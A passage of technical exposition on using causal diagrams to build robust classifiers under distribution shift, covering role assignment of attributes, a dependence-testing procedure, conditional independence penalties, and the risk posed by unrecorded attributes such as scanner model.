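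In the combined toy test, swapping the roles of lighting and viewing angle reduced accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%, about the same as the 64.0% from ordinary training. Most of the gain in this test therefore came from assigning the roles correctly.

Some parts of a diagram are testable. A standard test of independence can show whether an attribute is related to the label. Telling the three kinds of dependence apart is harder. Kaur and colleagues give a procedure for the case where the label depends on appearance, but it requires a record of every attribute, the same kind of dependence for all the attributes related to the label, and the same distribution of objects in every domain:

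1. If the label is independent of the domain among examples with the same attribute, the cause is selection.
2. Otherwise, if the image is independent of the domain among examples with the same attribute and label, the label affects the attribute.
3. If neither holds, there is a common cause.

When the objects differ between domains, observed data cannot separate these cases, and someone has to supply the answer.

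A mistake in the diagram does not always matter, because different diagrams can imply the same constraint. For example, sentence pairs that contradict each other often contain words such as "not". Kaur and colleagues classify these words as an effect of the label, while Veitch and colleagues allow for a common cause or selection, with the label influencing the text. Both accounts require independence within each label. In Veitch and colleagues' experiment, a penalty encouraging this independence greatly improved accuracy on the worst group of sentence pairs, while a penalty encouraging unconditional independence did not help.

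A missing attribute is a more serious problem. If the scanner model affects the images and correlates with the diagnosis, but nobody recorded it, training cannot include a penalty based on comparing images from different scanners. The trained model can then satisfy every constraint in the diagram and still rely on the scanner.
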